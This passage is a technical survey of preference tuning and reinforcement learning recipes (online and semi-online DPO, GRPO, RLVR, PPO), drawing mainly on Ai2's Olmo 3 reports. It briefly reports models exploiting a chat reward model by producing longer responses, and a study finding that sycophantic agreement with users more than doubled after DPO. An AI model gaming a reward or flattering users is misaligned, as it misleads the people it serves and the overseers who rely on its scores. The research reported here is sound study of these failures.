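In mathematics, copying the parameters every 100 updates worked as well as copying them after every update. The differences among the online and semi-online methods are about as large as the standard errors, so they don't show which method is best. In chat, training was unstable at an interval of 100, so the parameters had to be copied more often. The offline version did much worse in both settings, even though the program or reward model had scored its responses too. Training on fresh responses therefore seems to matter more than the choice between DPO and GRPO.

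The chat comparison may make offline DPO look weaker than it is. One pass over the 1,000 prompts took 32 updates and training lasted up to 1,500 updates, so offline DPO could train on the same responses about 47 times. The researchers reduced this problem by using separate prompts to choose the best checkpoint from each run.

Semi-online training saves time because many GPUs can generate responses in parallel without waiting for each update. DPO also needs less memory for activations than GRPO because it trains on only two responses per prompt rather than the whole group. However, DPO runs sometimes diverged suddenly, and in mathematics the responses could become extremely short if the reference policy was never updated.

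All the versions trained on the chat reward model were exposed to its errors. Responses grew longer in the online and semi-online runs because the reward model scored longer responses higher. Online DPO on chat alone also lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics together, with a program checking the mathematics, raised Math500 accuracy to 57.3% and still improved chat. A KL penalty or a different optimiser can't supply the information about correctness that the chat reward model lacks.

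### What developers publish

When a program can check an answer, developers often use the result as the reward. This method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), needs no reward model fitted to preferences. Preference data still has a place in these recipes, but its role has changed.

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is one of the most fully documented examples. Ai2 trained its reasoning models in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO. The DPO stage used 200,000 prompts. Ai2 treated each response from Qwen3 32B as preferred to one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B, so people didn't have to compare answers.

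In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, training on both responses in each pair worked better than training on the preferred response alone. Further fine-tuning on the preferred responses lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. In a separate test, the fine-tuned model scored 70.1. Adding DPO gave 72.7, adding reinforcement learning gave 71.9, and using both gave 74.1. These are single runs, but they suggest that DPO can prepare a model for reinforcement learning as well as substitute for it.

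For the 32-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning used far more compute than DPO. A full sweep of DPO learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs for each run. The first reinforcement learning runs took about five days, and Ai2 later continued the best one for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. That extension used about 113,000 GPU-hours, roughly a hundred times the most that any one DPO run in the sweep could have used. It raised the score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 47.6 to 68.1.

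About four-fifths of the reinforcement learning prompts for the reasoning models had answers or instructions that a program could check. The rest were general chat, where a language model scored the responses, sometimes against a reference answer. That part of training still depends on scores that can be wrong, even though Ai2 didn't train a reward model for it.

Automatic checks can also be incomplete. When Ai2 trained only on instructions that a program could verify, scores on that task rose but AlpacaEval scores fell. Mixing in other tasks, including chat scored by a judge, prevented the decline. Ai2 reports that dropping the KL penalty did not cause over-optimisation, but the run on verifiable instructions alone shows that a reward can be accurate about one requirement and still leave out others.

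Errors in the preference pairs can also persist through later training stages. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. Training only on pairs labelled by a GPT judge raised the rate less than training only on pairs from a strong and a weak model.

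Some recipes with verifiable rewards still use PPO. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports using it after a DPO stage for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For the later 32-billion-parameter model, Ai2 switched to GRPO and no longer needed a reward model. Programs already supplied the reward, so the reward model had presumably been used only to initialize PPO's value network. When *Tulu 3* used PPO on preferences, its average scores were slightly lower than DPO's.

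Other developers have combined the methods in different ways. According to Dong and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 3 with best-of-N selection, DPO and PPO. Lanchantin and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO at large scale on tasks with checkable answers and also trained on tasks without them. Ettinger and colleagues observe that most recent work on reasoning models had skipped preference tuning, with SmolLM3 as an exception.

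These examples come from developers who publish at least part of their methods. Dong and colleagues note that outsiders did not have full access to the data, models and training details behind the PPO results for Claude and Llama 2. OpenAI did not describe the main reward or the algorithm in its account of the GPT-4o update. These accounts therefore don't show how widely closed developers still use PPO with a learned reward, or whether they have compared it with DPO on the same labels.
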